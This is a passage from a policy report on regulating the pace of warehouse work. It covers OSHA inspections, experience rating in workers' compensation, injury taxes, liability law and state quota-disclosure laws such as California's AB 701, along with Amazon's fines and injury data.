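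Inspections look like good value on either estimate. Each cost OSHA about $3,400, or roughly $1,400 per serious injury prevented if an inspection prevented 2.4 such injuries, and $4,250 if it prevented 0.8 (Arnold Ventures' figure for injuries prevented). These amounts exclude employers' spending on repairs and changes.

It is less clear that the results apply to pace. In 2023, 82% of OSHA's inspections were safety inspections, which mainly cover hazards such as unguarded machines and unsafe forklifts. An inspector can see a missing guard in a minute, and the employer can usually replace it without slowing the line. A firm that has to slow its work gives up output every day, so it has more reason to resist. Compensation claims also miss many slow-onset disorders, so the effect on those is largely unknown.

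### Publicity and better targeting

Publicity can extend an inspection's effect to workplaces that no inspector visits. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases across the country when a penalty exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to measure the releases' effect, since workplaces just above and just below it should be similar. After a press release, other facilities within about three miles had 73% fewer violations, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does.

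The improvement came only in areas with strong unions. Johnson argues that employers feared costly responses from their workers more than the bad press. Publicity about a warehouse's pace might therefore achieve little where workers aren't organized to act on it. The maximum fine for a single serious violation is now a little over $16,000, so many findings about pace would never have reached the cutoff.

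If the regulator publishes injury rates, firms can look better by recording fewer injuries. They have less scope to do that when it publishes violations that its own inspectors found.

Better targeting could also prevent more injuries per inspection. OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of workplaces a year, and CBS News reported in 2023 that an inspector general's audit found OSHA had inspected little more than 4% of warehouses. Johnson, Levine and Toffel calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by using machine learning to choose workplaces where it predicted the most injuries, or where it predicted that an inspection would prevent the most. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, they estimate that this would mean up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade.

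Those predictions rely on employers' own injury reports, so a firm that hides injuries could escape attention. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* similarly argues that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that comply fully and away from some that under-report. OSHA's old programme partly allowed for this by also targeting some employers that reported very low rates or didn't respond. For warehouses, a regulator could add required work rates, warnings and staff turnover to the data behind the predictions, and keep some inspections random to check whether the software was directing inspectors to the right sites.

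### Assessing the software before its launch

An audit finds harm after people have been exposed to it, whereas an algorithmic impact assessment is meant to be done before an organization starts using a system. The organization sets out in writing whom the system could affect and how, and what it will do to prevent harm. Zanoni and colleagues want the law to require a health and safety assessment before a warehouse introduces new digital technology, followed by continuous monitoring of its short-term and long-term effects. They would include stress and isolation as well as physical injury, and they want labour inspectorates funded to enforce the duty.

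A useful assessment of an algorithmic manager would predict the load on workers in each task at the planned rate and name the load at which the firm must switch back to the old settings. Without these numbers, a firm could satisfy the requirement with a general statement of its commitment to safety. An auditor could later compare the predictions with the measured loads.

Completed assessments of pace-setting software are hard to find in public. The US line-speed studies come closest, but they came too late to serve as advance assessments, because poultry plants began receiving permission to run faster in 2018, seven years before the results came out.

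Software changes much faster than a slaughter line. Nobody could write a new assessment for each decision of a tool like Amazon's load balancer, which rechecks staffing every few minutes. A firm could assess the range of rates and loads that the scheduler may choose from, and repeat the assessment before widening that range. Otherwise, it could get approval for a gentle pace and later run a very different one.

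## Insurance premiums, injury charges and lawsuits

An impact assessment may prevent some injuries, but it doesn't change who pays for the rest, whereas insurance premiums, taxes on injuries and damages can make the firm pay. Regulators then don't have to know what pace is unsafe, because a firm that pays for each injury has its own reason to find out.

Most US employers already pay for injuries through workers' compensation insurance. Insurers start with a base rate for each line of work, so a roofing company pays far more per dollar of payroll than an accounting firm. They then raise or lower each employer's premium according to its past claims, which is called experience rating, so that a careful roofing company pays less than a careless one.

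### What one more claim costs

NCCI's *ABCs of Experience Rating* explains the method that most states use. (NCCI is the National Council on Compensation Insurance, which collects claims data and recommends rates.) It compares an employer's claims, usually over three years, with those expected of an average employer with the same payroll in the same kind of work. The insurer then multiplies the premium by

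factor = (P + W × X + (1 − W) × X₀ + B) ÷ (P₀ + X₀ + B).

P is the sum of the first $18,000 of each claim, and X is the sum of everything above that. P₀ and X₀ are the expected values of P and X. W is a weight between 0 and 1 that grows with the employer's size, and B is a stabilizing amount that stops a single claim from moving the factor too far.

In NCCI's worked example, P is $68,584, X is $31,985, P₀ is $56,172, X₀ is $120,018, W is 0.14 and B is $47,400. The numerator is $223,677 and the denominator is $223,590, so the factor is 1.00 and the employer pays the ordinary premium.

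Suppose one more worker hurts a shoulder, loses time from work and makes a claim that costs $50,000. The first $18,000 counts in full and the other $32,000 counts at 14%, which adds $22,480 to the top of the fraction. The factor rises to 1.10. If the premium stays at $82,425, the figure the example lists for one of its years, the claim costs the employer about $8,300 a year for three years, or $24,900 in total. Other employers' premiums cover the rest.

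The same arithmetic gives very different results for other claims.

| Added lost-time claims | New factor | Extra premium over three years | Share of the claims' cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of $5,000 | 1.22 | $55,300 | 111% |
| One of $50,000 | 1.10 | $24,900 | 50% |
| One of $500,000 | 1.23 | $55,800 | 11% |

The largest claim has so little effect partly because states cap how much of a claim counts, at $250,000 in NCCI's illustration. NCCI defends the heavy weight on small claims as good forecasting. How much an accident costs depends a good deal on luck, so an employer with ten small claims is likely to cost more in future than one with a single large claim. This weighting is reasonable for an insurer, but as an incentive it means that an employer pays in full for the many minor strains its pace produces and only about a ninth of the claim when it permanently disables a worker.

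It also makes hiding small injuries profitable. In this example, reporting a $5,000 lost-time claim adds about $5,500 to later premiums, so the employer would save money by quietly paying the worker's costs. Most states reduce the temptation by counting only 30% of any claim that involves medical care but no lost wages, which lowers the added premium on a $5,000 claim to about $1,700. But the discount also gives the employer a reason to keep an injured worker on light duty, whether or not that is good for the injury.

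Leigh and Marcin estimate that workers' compensation covers about a fifth of all injury costs. If so, an employer that repays half of a typical claim, as in this example, pays about a tenth of the total. In the invented pace model, a firm that pays a tenth of injury costs chooses a pace of 290 items an hour, compared with the best overall pace of 225.

Very small employers have even less reason to slow the pace of work. If their premiums fall below a threshold, which varies by state, they get no experience rating and pay the ordinary premium whatever their injury record.

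### Why slow disorders escape the premium

The premium for a policy that began in January 2021 would generally reflect claims under the policies that began in 2017, 2018 and 2019. The year before a policy starts doesn't count, because insurers need time to value the claims. Suppose a warehouse raises its work rate in January 2026 and a picker injures a shoulder in 2028. The warehouse pays a higher premium from 2030 through 2032. The manager who raised the rate was rewarded for the extra throughput in 2026 and may have left before the premium rises.

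The higher premium may also go to the wrong firm. In France, a public insurer covers work injuries, and its rule is to charge a musculoskeletal disorder to the last firm where the worker faced the harmful conditions, even if earlier jobs did the same damage. A picker who develops a disorder after five years at a fast warehouse and six months at a slower one can therefore raise the slower firm's contributions. Lengagne and Afrite (2015), in *Experience Rating, Incidence of Musculoskeletal Disorders and Related Absences*, explain that if a worker faced those conditions at two firms at once, the insurer charges neither, so a disorder may not raise any firm's contributions if the worker had two part-time warehouse jobs.

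Employers also have room to dispute claims. In France, a doctor has to consider how often, how long and how intensely the worker did each task, and the employer can contest each of those details. If the worker loses or gives up, the disorder never counts toward the employer's premium.

### Firms that insure themselves

A self-insured firm pays its accepted claims directly, though it may buy separate cover for very large ones. The $50,000 shoulder claim therefore costs the firm $50,000, and the payments begin at once. This is the strongest incentive among insurance arrangements, but it only partly corrects the problem. If accepted claims cover a fifth of the total harm, the firm in the pace model slows from 290 items an hour to 281.

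Some evidence suggests that self-insurance saves lives. Asfaw and Pana-Cryan (2010), in *The impact of self-insuring for workers' compensation on workplace fatality rates*, compared US states and found fewer deaths at work where more firms insured themselves. A ten-point rise in the share of self-insured firms went with a fall of 4.5 percentage points in the fatality rate, which presumably means 4.5%. *Self-insuring for workers' compensation benefits and occupational fatalities*, which describes a similar analysis of data from 1998 to 2005, explains that deaths were counted because merely discouraging claims would not be expected to reduce them. The analysis allowed for differences in firm size and industry, but a comparison of states can't show that the self-insured firms were the ones that became safer.

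The evidence on what happens after an injury is less encouraging. Seabury (2012) found that self-insured firms were much more likely than insured ones to still employ an injured worker five years later, but the share of injured workers who had any job was similar in both groups. Self-insured firms also tend to be large, so they have more jobs into which they can move an injured worker.

### A premium class for warehouses that monitor speed

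Washington State has come close to charging employers for the pace they set. It used to charge Amazon's fulfilment centres the same base rate as other general warehouses. Amazon's claims were driving up the rate for all of them, according to WorkCompCentral's *Amazon's Claim Frequency Drives Proposal for New Classification*, a trade news item that drew on the Seattle Times. The average rate rose from $1.60 per hour worked in 2019 to $1.89 in 2020, so slower warehouses were paying for injuries in Amazon's buildings.

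Washington State created a separate workers' compensation class for fulfillment centers. Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Fulfillment centers classification* (2020) lists its defining features, which include robots, same-day or two-day delivery, and businesses that "emphasize quick timelines and monitor employees for speed". Associated Press' *Washington state to boost workers' comp rates for Amazon* (2020) reported that the new rate would be 15% higher from January 2021, above the rates for 260 other industries, including mechanized logging.

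The gap has since widened. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries lists 2026 base rates of $3.52 an hour for fulfilment centres and $1.65 for warehouses, a difference of about $3,700 over a 2,000-hour work year.

Washington is the only state where workers pay a significant portion of the workers' compensation premium, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries. The department's *Washington Average Workers' Compensation Premium Rate Going Up 4.9% in 2024* explains that employers and workers split three of the premium's four components equally. By that rule, a fulfilment-centre worker pays about 61 cents an hour in 2026 and an ordinary warehouse worker 36 cents, so the people at the greatest risk from a fast pace pay roughly $500 a year more for the insurance.

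A charge per hour also raises the premium on each item when work slows down. The employer's part of the 2026 rate is $2.91 an hour, which is 0.97 cents an item at 300 items an hour and about 1.3 cents at 225. The premium per item stays higher at the slower pace until the rate falls by at least a quarter, and the rate can't fall until several years of better claims have entered the calculation. States that charge by payroll have the same problem.

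The definition also has a gap. A business belongs to the class only if it has every listed feature, one of which is selling its own branded goods online. A warehouse that only packs other companies' orders therefore stays in the cheaper class, however closely its software times the staff. Still, the split stopped other warehouses from subsidizing the cost of Amazon's injuries, as they would under a pooled rate.

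### Fewer injuries or fewer accepted claims?

Most studies of experience rating count claims. The number of claims that an insurer accepts is

accepted claims = injuries × share reported × share accepted.

If 100 workers are hurt, 60% report it and the insurer accepts 90% of the reports, there are 54 accepted claims. A 15% drop, to about 46, could mean either that 15 fewer people got hurt or that the same 100 got hurt and only 51% reported it. The employer's premium falls by the same amount in both cases.

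Deaths are a more reliable measure than reported injuries, because employers can rarely hide them. Moore and Viscusi (1989), in *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 survey of US workers with federal data on deaths at work. They estimated that fatality rates would be over 20% higher without workers' compensation. Their results suggest that the pressure of higher premiums on employers at least offset any added danger from insured workers having less to lose from an accident. This is good evidence that insurance costs change what firms do, but it concerns the system as a whole in the early 1980s and is based on deaths, which high pick rates rarely cause.

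In *Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms*, Tompa, Trevithick and McLeod (2007) found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries, and strong evidence that penalties do so when regulators actually impose them. They cautioned that few studies had examined experience rating, and that most of those relied on crude measures or on natural experiments created by policy changes.

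The best evidence on musculoskeletal disorders comes from one such accident. Until 2007, the insurance office in the French region of North-Picardy seldom charged these disorders to the firms concerned. In 2004 it charged firms for only 441 of the 1,536 cases it recognized. The national office then made the region follow the standard rule, and employers began to notice the change in the second half of 2008. Lengagne and Afrite compared establishments in the region with a matched control group.

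| Change from 2008 to 2009, relative to the control group | Effect |
|---|---|
| Disorders charged per establishment | −15% |
| Days of absence from those disorders | −14% |
| Wage benefits for those disorders | −19% |

The effect came from industries where such disorders are common, such as manufacturing, construction and the food trade. There was no clear effect in other industries or among very small or new firms, whose contributions didn't depend on their own claims. The lack of a clear effect among those firms makes it less likely that some other change in the region explains the result. A year later, only the fall in wage benefits was still statistically significant, and only by a loose standard.

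But the first row counts disorders charged to employers, so a firm could improve that figure by persuading the insurer not to charge a case to any employer, even if no worker's health improved. Lengagne and Afrite say they can't tell whether health improved or whether firms discouraged claims and pushed out workers prone to these disorders. They suspect that much of the effect came from getting people back to work sooner. They also note that the new bills came with a list of each firm's cases, so some employers may have responded to the information as much as to the cost.

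California's results are similarly ambiguous. In *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (2023), a report from the state's insurance rating bureau, Zhang, Li and colleagues studied 14,757 employers whose factor had risen from below average to above average. By the third year, their claims had fallen 8% more than those of other rated employers, and their lost-time claims 11% more. Averaged over the three years, the effect was 8% for medium-sized employers, 5% for large ones and 2% for small ones.

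Claims tend to fall after an unusually bad year anyway, so Zhang and colleagues measured the change from a later, calmer year. Lost-time claims fell more than total claims. This is encouraging, because they would probably have fallen less than the total if employers had only been hiding minor injuries. But the pattern would be the same if employers had moved more injured workers to light duty instead of giving them time off.

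The same report found that claims at employers experience rated for the first time fell 17% more than at similar unrated firms, but the difference could be due to chance. An earlier study by RAND, a US research institute, found that insured losses at newly rated firms fell by 6% to 9%, according to WorkCompCentral.

The clearest signs of claims management come from Ontario, Canada. The Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating focuses on post-injury practices, IWH study suggests* (2012) describes a study of 21,558 firms from 1998 to 2007. Firms with stronger experience rating had fewer lost-time claims, but more claims without lost time and no fewer claims for permanent impairment. They also had more denied claims, and more claims that reopened after the three years in which a claim affects the employer's premium. Some denied claims are surely unfounded, but if the firms had mainly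 been making work safer, permanent injuries should have been rarer too.

A related analysis of the same firms, *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation*, looked at what happened after Ontario sharply strengthened the incentive in 2004. Claims for musculoskeletal disorders and permanent impairment both fell, but the declines followed long-term trends, so they are weak evidence of the incentive's effect.

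Together, the studies make it likely that firms respond when injuries cost them more. But for the disorders most closely tied to pace, the studies can't show whether work becomes safer or fewer cases are reported.

### A tax on injuries

The economist Robert S. Smith examined a more direct charge in *The Feasibility of an "Injury Tax" Approach to Occupational Safety* (1974), a few years after Congress created OSHA. The government would collect a fixed sum for every injury and let each firm choose how to reduce injuries, instead of writing detailed rules and sending inspectors to enforce them.

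The right tax is the part of an injury's cost that the firm doesn't already pay:

tax per injury = (1 − s) × total cost of the injury.

If an injury's total cost is $50,000 and the firm pays a fifth of it, the tax is $40,000 per injury. In the pace model, this tax makes the firm slow from 281 items an hour to 225. The government doesn't need to know how pace affects injuries, which is an advantage because Amazon's own analysts couldn't agree on it. A warehouse might find that better shelving prevents more injuries than a lower quota, and the tax would reward that too.

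Reporting is the main weakness of an injury tax. An insurance claim brings the worker medical care and wages, so the worker has a reason to make one. The proceeds of a tax go to the government, so the worker gains nothing by reporting the injury. If inspectors discover one in ten hidden injuries and the fine for hiding one is $16,000, hiding an injury costs the firm $1,600 on average and saves it $40,000. The fine would have to exceed $400,000 to make reporting cheaper than hiding. Checking hospital records would catch fractures but miss most of the sore shoulders that workers treat at home.

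Small employers pose another difficulty, because their tax bills would mostly reflect luck. At a rate of five injuries per 100 workers a year, a firm with ten workers has a 60% chance of having no injuries in a year. Halving the risk raises that chance only to 78%. A single injury could cost the firm a year's profit. Insurance against the tax would protect the firm from ruin, but the insurer would also struggle to tell a careful firm from a lucky one. NCCI gives small employers low weights for this reason.

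A warehouse with 1,000 workers would have about 50 injuries a year at the same rate. Cutting them to 40 would save $400,000 in tax, and a change that large over several years would be hard to attribute to chance. So a tax suits large, software-run sites better than the average workplace. For disorders that appear after the worker has left, the government could instead tax physical load, such as each lift above the NIOSH limit, but it would then need data on weights, heights and forces, which an injury tax was meant to avoid.

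### Why the law might make the pace-setter liable

Unlike a tax, a lawsuit gives injured people a reason to come forward, because they receive the damages. The question is whom they should be able to sue. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, rather than on whoever physically caused it, since an accident usually has several causes.

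A firm can protect a picker's shoulder by changing a number in its software, whereas the picker has to work more slowly and risk losing the job. Lengagne and Afrite give a similar reason for making employers liable: they can do more than employees to prevent injuries and know more about the risks. Workers can take some precautions more easily than the firm can, such as fetching a step stool, but how much a worker loses by taking them depends on the firm's quota.

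In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared the two main forms of liability. Under strict liability, the firm pays for every injury its activity causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable.

In the pace model, strict liability and negligence can both produce the best pace, which is 225 items an hour. A strictly liable firm chooses that pace because it pays all the injury costs, and it keeps $101.25 a shift. Under negligence, suppose courts treat any pace up to 225 as reasonable. The firm again chooses 225, because there it pays no damages and keeps $126.56 a shift, while at 300 it would pay for all its injuries and keep $90.

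A negligence rule depends on the court choosing the right pace. If judges accept an industry norm of 281 items an hour as reasonable, the firm will run at that pace. Shavell also showed that negligence doesn't control how much of an activity a firm carries on. A court would consider whether the picking was too fast, but hardly whether customers needed same-day delivery. At 225 items an hour, each shift still causes $25.31 in injury costs that the firm doesn't pay, so it will sell more same-day delivery than it would if customers had to cover those costs.

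In later work, Shavell set out when regulation is likely to work better than lawsuits. Lawsuits fail to deter when the firm can't pay the damages, or when victims are unlikely to sue because the harm is spread out, slow to appear or hard to trace. A large warehouse operator can usually pay, but a work-related shoulder disorder closely fits the second condition.

### The bar on suing an employer

Employees usually can't sue their employer over injuries caused by the pace of work, because workers' compensation replaces their right to sue for most work injuries. This rule, called the exclusive remedy, spares workers from proving fault. But it also removes the threat of a large verdict and limits the employer's bill to what the compensation system pays.

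Texas is an exception, since private employers there may decline to join the system. Their employees can then sue for ordinary negligence.

Elsewhere, most states allow a suit if the employer harmed the worker intentionally, but they define intent differently. Some require that the employer meant to injure the worker, while others require only that it knew an injury was substantially certain. In *Laidlow v. Hariton Machinery* (2002), New Jersey's Supreme Court let a worker whose hand was badly injured sue an employer that had kept a machine's safety guard tied back for years and released it when inspectors came.

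A high quota is harder to fit into this exception than a missing guard. The operator of a warehouse with 1,000 workers can be almost sure that some of them will get hurt this year, but can't predict which ones. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, would apply the substantial-certainty test only to harm to a particular person or a small group in one place. Without a limit like this, every railway and construction company would be an intentional wrongdoer, because each can predict roughly how many people it will injure.

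In Washington State, a worker must show that the employer actually knew an injury was certain and wilfully disregarded this. In *Walston v. Boeing* (2014), a case about asbestos, the state's Supreme Court held that knowing of a risk of disease was not enough. The court relaxed the rule for diseases that take a long time to appear in *Cockrum v. C.H. Murphy/Clark-Ullman* (2025), accepting virtual certainty instead of certainty. A worker whose shoulder wore out over several years might try to use that decision, but would still have to show that the firm was virtually certain of the harm. The link between pace and injury is much less settled than the link between asbestos and cancer.

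The exception also gives firms a reason not to study their own workers' injuries. Such research may produce documents that prove the firm knew about the harm, and a firm that does none has nothing to disclose. Courts could reduce this problem by treating a firm that ignores a warning more harshly than one that tests a remedy.

### Domino's and the 30-minute guarantee

The exclusive remedy applies only to the employer's own workers. Anyone else hit by a hurrying driver can sue the employer, and one such lawsuit helped end the best-known delivery deadline in the United States.

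Domino's Pizza guaranteed delivery within 30 minutes. Late pizzas were free at first and later discounted. Critics said the guarantee made drivers speed. In 1992 the company paid $2.8 million to settle a case over a woman killed in a crash in Indiana, but kept the guarantee. In December 1993 a jury in St. Louis awarded nearly $79 million, almost all of it punitive damages, to a woman hurt when a Domino's driver ran a red light. Within days the company dropped the guarantee nationwide. Its founder, Tom Monaghan, blamed a public perception of reckless driving. The injured woman later accepted about $15 million.

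The timing strongly suggests that the verdict mattered, though bad publicity also added pressure. It is much less clear how many crashes the change prevented. Managers could still time their drivers after the company dropped the slogan, and in 2007 it revived the theme with the line "You Got 30 Minutes", this time without a guarantee.

That case was unusually easy for a jury to decide. The victim was not covered by workers' compensation, so she could take her claim to court. Her injury happened at a known moment, and the pace rule was a public promise that anyone could understand. A warehouse picker with a worn tendon has to claim through workers' compensation, has no date of injury, and works to a quota hidden in software that the firm can change overnight. Lawsuits are therefore much more likely to restrain delivery deadlines than warehouse work rates.

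### Contractors and the firms that direct them

The same kind of claim can reach a company that directs a driver's work but contracts with a small delivery company to employ the driver. In 2024 a jury in Gwinnett County, Georgia, awarded $16.2 million to the family of a child hit by an Amazon delivery van. The driver worked for one of Amazon's delivery contractors, but the jury put 85% of the responsibility on Amazon. One verdict doesn't settle the law, and other juries may see the relationship differently.

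An injured driver who works for a contractor has a harder time suing the company that hired the contractor than a bystander would. In California, the hiring company usually isn't liable to the contractor's employees. Under *Hooker v. Department of Transportation* (2002), it can be liable if it keeps control over their work and uses that control in a way that contributes to the injury. A company whose app sets the route, the order of stops and the deadline exercises some control. The driver must still prove that the deadline, rather than a moment's inattention, led to the crash.

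Self-employed drivers can sue a platform for negligence because they lack the workers' compensation that replaces such suits for employees. But if they prove that the platform had too much control over their work, a court may decide that they were employees. They would then gain workers' compensation but lose the right to sue. Many contracts also send disputes to private arbitration, where there is no jury to award punitive damages.

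Agency workers in a warehouse may be in the weakest position. Many states treat the warehouse, the agency's client, as a second employer once it directs the worker's daily tasks, and let it share the agency's protection from lawsuits. The worker can then sue neither the agency that pays the premium nor the client whose software sets the pace. *Experience rating*, from the Ontario advocacy site Injured Workers Online, argues that experience rating encourages firms to pass their more dangerous jobs to agencies for similar reasons. The site offers more argument than data, but the incentive it describes is real. A legislature could remove that incentive by counting injuries to agency workers on the client's premises in the client's experience rating.

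### Could the software's vendor be liable?

A company that only sells scheduling software does not have an employer's immunity from injury lawsuits. Injured workers have long sued the makers of unguarded presses while collecting compensation from their employers, and in principle they could sue a software vendor in the same way. No well-known judgment holds a vendor liable for musculoskeletal disorders caused by a work rate, so whether such a suit would succeed has to be inferred from related cases.

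One obstacle is that US product-liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have often doubted whether software is a product, though this is changing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over the design of a chatbot app to go ahead. The ruling came at an early stage and didn't decide whether the design was defective.

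*Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California, concerns software that screens job applicants. In 2024 the judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers using its software, because they had handed it part of the job of rejecting applicants. In 2025 she allowed older applicants to pursue age-discrimination claims together. An employer that lets a vendor's software set work rates has arguably handed over part of a supervisor's job in a similar way. But discrimination law explicitly covers employers' agents, while an injury suit would have to rest on negligence or a defective product. If a court treated the vendor as the employer's agent, the vendor might also claim the employer's immunity from injury suits.

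The European Union has gone further by statute. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defects, even without proof of fault. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. Each of these rules would help workers whose disorders develop slowly, because they seldom have the data to prove a claim and often learn of the harm late.

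The worker would still have to show a defect. If a customer sets a quota of 420 items an hour and the scheduler enforces it, the vendor can reply that the software did what the customer asked. The claim would be stronger if the software raised the pace on its own, filled every pause with new tasks, or offered no way to limit physical load. Under Calabresi's test, the vendor is sometimes the party that can prevent injuries at the lowest cost, because a load limit added once would be available in every customer's warehouse. But the customer has information the vendor may lack, such as the weight of the boxes.

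The directive also counts a firm that develops software for its own use as a manufacturer. Courts haven't yet heard a case testing whether employees could use this against an employer such as Amazon, despite national rules that limit suits against employers. Independent vendors can prepare more easily. They could build in a maximum pace that customers can't switch off, or write contracts requiring any customer that sets a pace above the recommended rate to reimburse them for any damages they pay.

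## Laws that disclose or limit quotas

A lawsuit over pace usually comes after somebody is hurt, but a legislature can regulate the quota beforehand. Suppose a warehouse requires workers to handle 420 items an hour. A disclosure law requires the employer to tell workers the quota and what will happen if they miss it. A law that protects breaks allows the quota unless workers would have to skip meals, skip bathroom trips or violate safety rules to meet it. A cap of, say, 300 items an hour forbids the quota outright.

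Disclosure can still slow the work indirectly. Applicants who know the quota can ask for more pay or look elsewhere, and unions that know it can bargain over it. But an employer that can easily replace its staff may disclose the quota without lowering it. US states that regulate warehouse quotas have relied on disclosure and on protecting breaks. The main US example of a numerical cap comes from slaughterhouses.

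### California's AB 701, clause by clause

Other states have largely followed the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 701* (2021), which took effect in January 2022.

Section 2100 covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. Agency workers count toward these totals if the employer controls their hours or working conditions. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Frequently Asked questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)* says the law applies to general warehousing, wholesalers and online retailers, but not to farm-product warehouses.

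The same section defines a quota as a speed, number of tasks or amount of material that a worker must meet within a set period, no longer than a shift, or risk punishment. California counts a bad performance review as punishment, along with lost hours and dismissal.

Section 2101 requires the employer to give each new worker a written description of every quota, including the number required and the possible punishment for missing it. It doesn't expressly require a new notice when the number changes, but section 2102 bars employers from punishing a worker for missing a quota the employer hasn't disclosed.

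Section 2102 also bans quotas that prevent workers from taking meal or rest breaks, using the bathroom (including the walk there) or following safety law. The section allows a quota that harms workers if they can still do all of these things while meeting it. Suppose the target is 3,360 items in eight paid hours, or 420 an hour. Two ten-minute rest breaks leave seven hours and 40 minutes, so a worker who takes both must pick about 438 an hour. If workers can keep that up, the protection for breaks doesn't prohibit the quota, even if the pace makes their shoulders sore. The protection for safety would prohibit it only if a safety law or standard limited the load.

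Under section 2103, time that a worker spends complying with safety law counts as productive. If a safety rule requires a picker to fetch a step stool, for example, the employer has to credit that time. The protection is much less clear when no rule requires the stool and the picker fetches it only to avoid straining a shoulder.

Under Section 2104, workers can request their own speed data for the past 90 days if they believe a quota made them miss a break or violate a safety law. The employer has 21 days to supply it. Ninety days of data is too little to cover a disorder that builds up over a year. A current worker can ask again every few months, but a former worker can ask only once.

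If an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of a first request or a complaint, section 2105 treats it as retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. Workers can also ask a court to order compliance. Sections 2106 and 2107 let state agencies demand quota records after a complaint and put the Labor Commissioner in charge of enforcement.

Section 2107 also links quotas to injuries. If a warehouse or employer has an injury rate at least 1.5 times the industry average, safety or compensation officials must notify the commissioner, who decides whether to investigate. Amazon's own injuries raise that average, which weakens the trigger. Its 2023 rate was over 30% above the average, so on national figures the company as a whole would not reach the threshold, although some of its warehouses could.

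A benchmark that leaves out the largest employer would avoid this. Fanger (2024), in *Amazon Says Its Injury Rates Are Down*, reports such a calculation by the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group. Among warehouses with over 1,000 workers, Amazon had 6.5 injuries per 100 workers, 71% more than the 3.8 at the others. Amazon replied that its competitors report injuries under different industry codes.

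### How the other states differ

| State and start date | Employers covered | What workers can find out | What the law bans | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, January 2022 | 100 workers at one site or 1,000 in the state | Quotas at hire; own speed data for 90 days | Quotas that prevent breaks, bathroom use or compliance with safety law | Labor Commissioner |
| New York, June 2023 | Same | Also quota changes, within two business days, and similar workers' combined data | Quotas that prevent breaks or bathroom use | Department of Labor |
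| Minnesota, August 2023 | 250 at one site or 1,000 in the state | Also quota increases, at least one working day ahead, and similar workers' combined data | As in California, plus quotas that prevent prayer | Department of Labor and Industry |
| Washington, July 2024 | Same as California | Also quota changes; own and combined data for six months | As in California, plus quotas that leave too little time to reach break areas or fetch safety equipment | Department of Labor & Industries |
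| Oregon, January 2025 | Same as California | Quotas at hire and changes within two business days; own speed data | Punishment for missing an undisclosed quota | Bureau of Labor and Industries |

All five states ban employers from punishing workers for missing undisclosed quotas, and Oregon's law comes closest to requiring only disclosure. Rhode Island has since passed a quota law, and *Warehouse Quota Notice Laws*, by Littler, a law firm that represents employers, groups it with the other five.

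Combined data are useful when an employer ranks its workers, because a picker who handles 250 items an hour can't tell how she compares without knowing the others' rates. Advance notice matters because software can change a quota overnight. Under a rule that allows two business days for notice, a worker could spend two shifts at a new pace before written notice arrives, though the employer could not punish anyone for missing the new quota in the meantime.

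Minnesota's injury trigger is also stricter than California's. Minnesota must open an investigation when an injury rate is 30% above the industry average, a level Amazon would have reached on the 2023 national figures.

### New York's injury-reduction law

In 2024 New York added a second law, the Warehouse Worker Injury Reduction Act, which took effect in June 2025. Employers covered by the state's quota law must have a qualified ergonomist evaluate their jobs in writing for hazards such as a rapid pace, forceful movements and awkward postures. They must then correct the hazards, train workers and involve them in the injury-reduction programme.

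The quota law would let a warehouse keep a rate of 420 picks an hour if its pickers could still take their breaks. Under the injury-reduction law, an ergonomist might find that the same rate overloads their shoulders, and the employer would then have to act. But that law sets no numerical limit, so the result depends on what an ergonomist paid by the employer considers safe. The employer could also correct the hazard without changing the quota, by moving shelves or adding lifting aids.

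Workers at JFK8, Amazon's warehouse on Staten Island, say the two laws have changed little. They accuse Amazon of sidestepping one and ignoring the other, according to Open Society Foundations' *After Injuries, Amazon Union Members Win a State Investigation* (2026). One of them, Wajdy Bzezi, repeatedly grabbed items from a metal shelf and developed trigger finger, in which a tendon catches and the finger locks. He was off work for nearly a year and a half and lost two apartments.

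In early November 2026, after the Amazon Labor Union pressured the company, New York's Department of Labor opened an investigation into practices at the warehouse, which has about 6,000 workers. Open Society Foundations helps fund the union's campaign, so its account is not neutral. The investigation had only just begun, and its opening does not establish that Amazon broke either law.

### California's fines against Amazon

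In the best-known penalty under these laws, California fined Amazon $5.9 million in May 2024 for failing to give workers at two warehouses written quotas. 404 Media's *California Fines Amazon $6 Million for 59,017 Separate Warehouse Violations* reports 46,697 violations at one warehouse and 12,320 at the other, at $100 each.

Amazon denied having fixed quotas and appealed. It was waiting for a hearing when KQED published *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules* that June, and the outcome does not appear to be public.

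The company says it evaluates people over a long period and against others at the site. Both points matter under California's definition of a quota. A standard that applies only over several months might fall outside the definition, which covers periods no longer than a shift. But an hourly rate averaged over several months is still an hourly rate, and a worker who can lose a job over it has the same reason to hurry.

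A quota based on comparison with colleagues is harder to put into a written notice, since nobody knows this month's passing rate until the month ends. Labor Commissioner Lilia García-Brower said this peer-to-peer system was just what the law was meant to prevent, according to SHRM's *Amazon Fined $5.9M for Alleged Violations of Warehouse Quotas Law*. If Amazon won on this point, other employers could avoid disclosure by replacing fixed targets with rankings.

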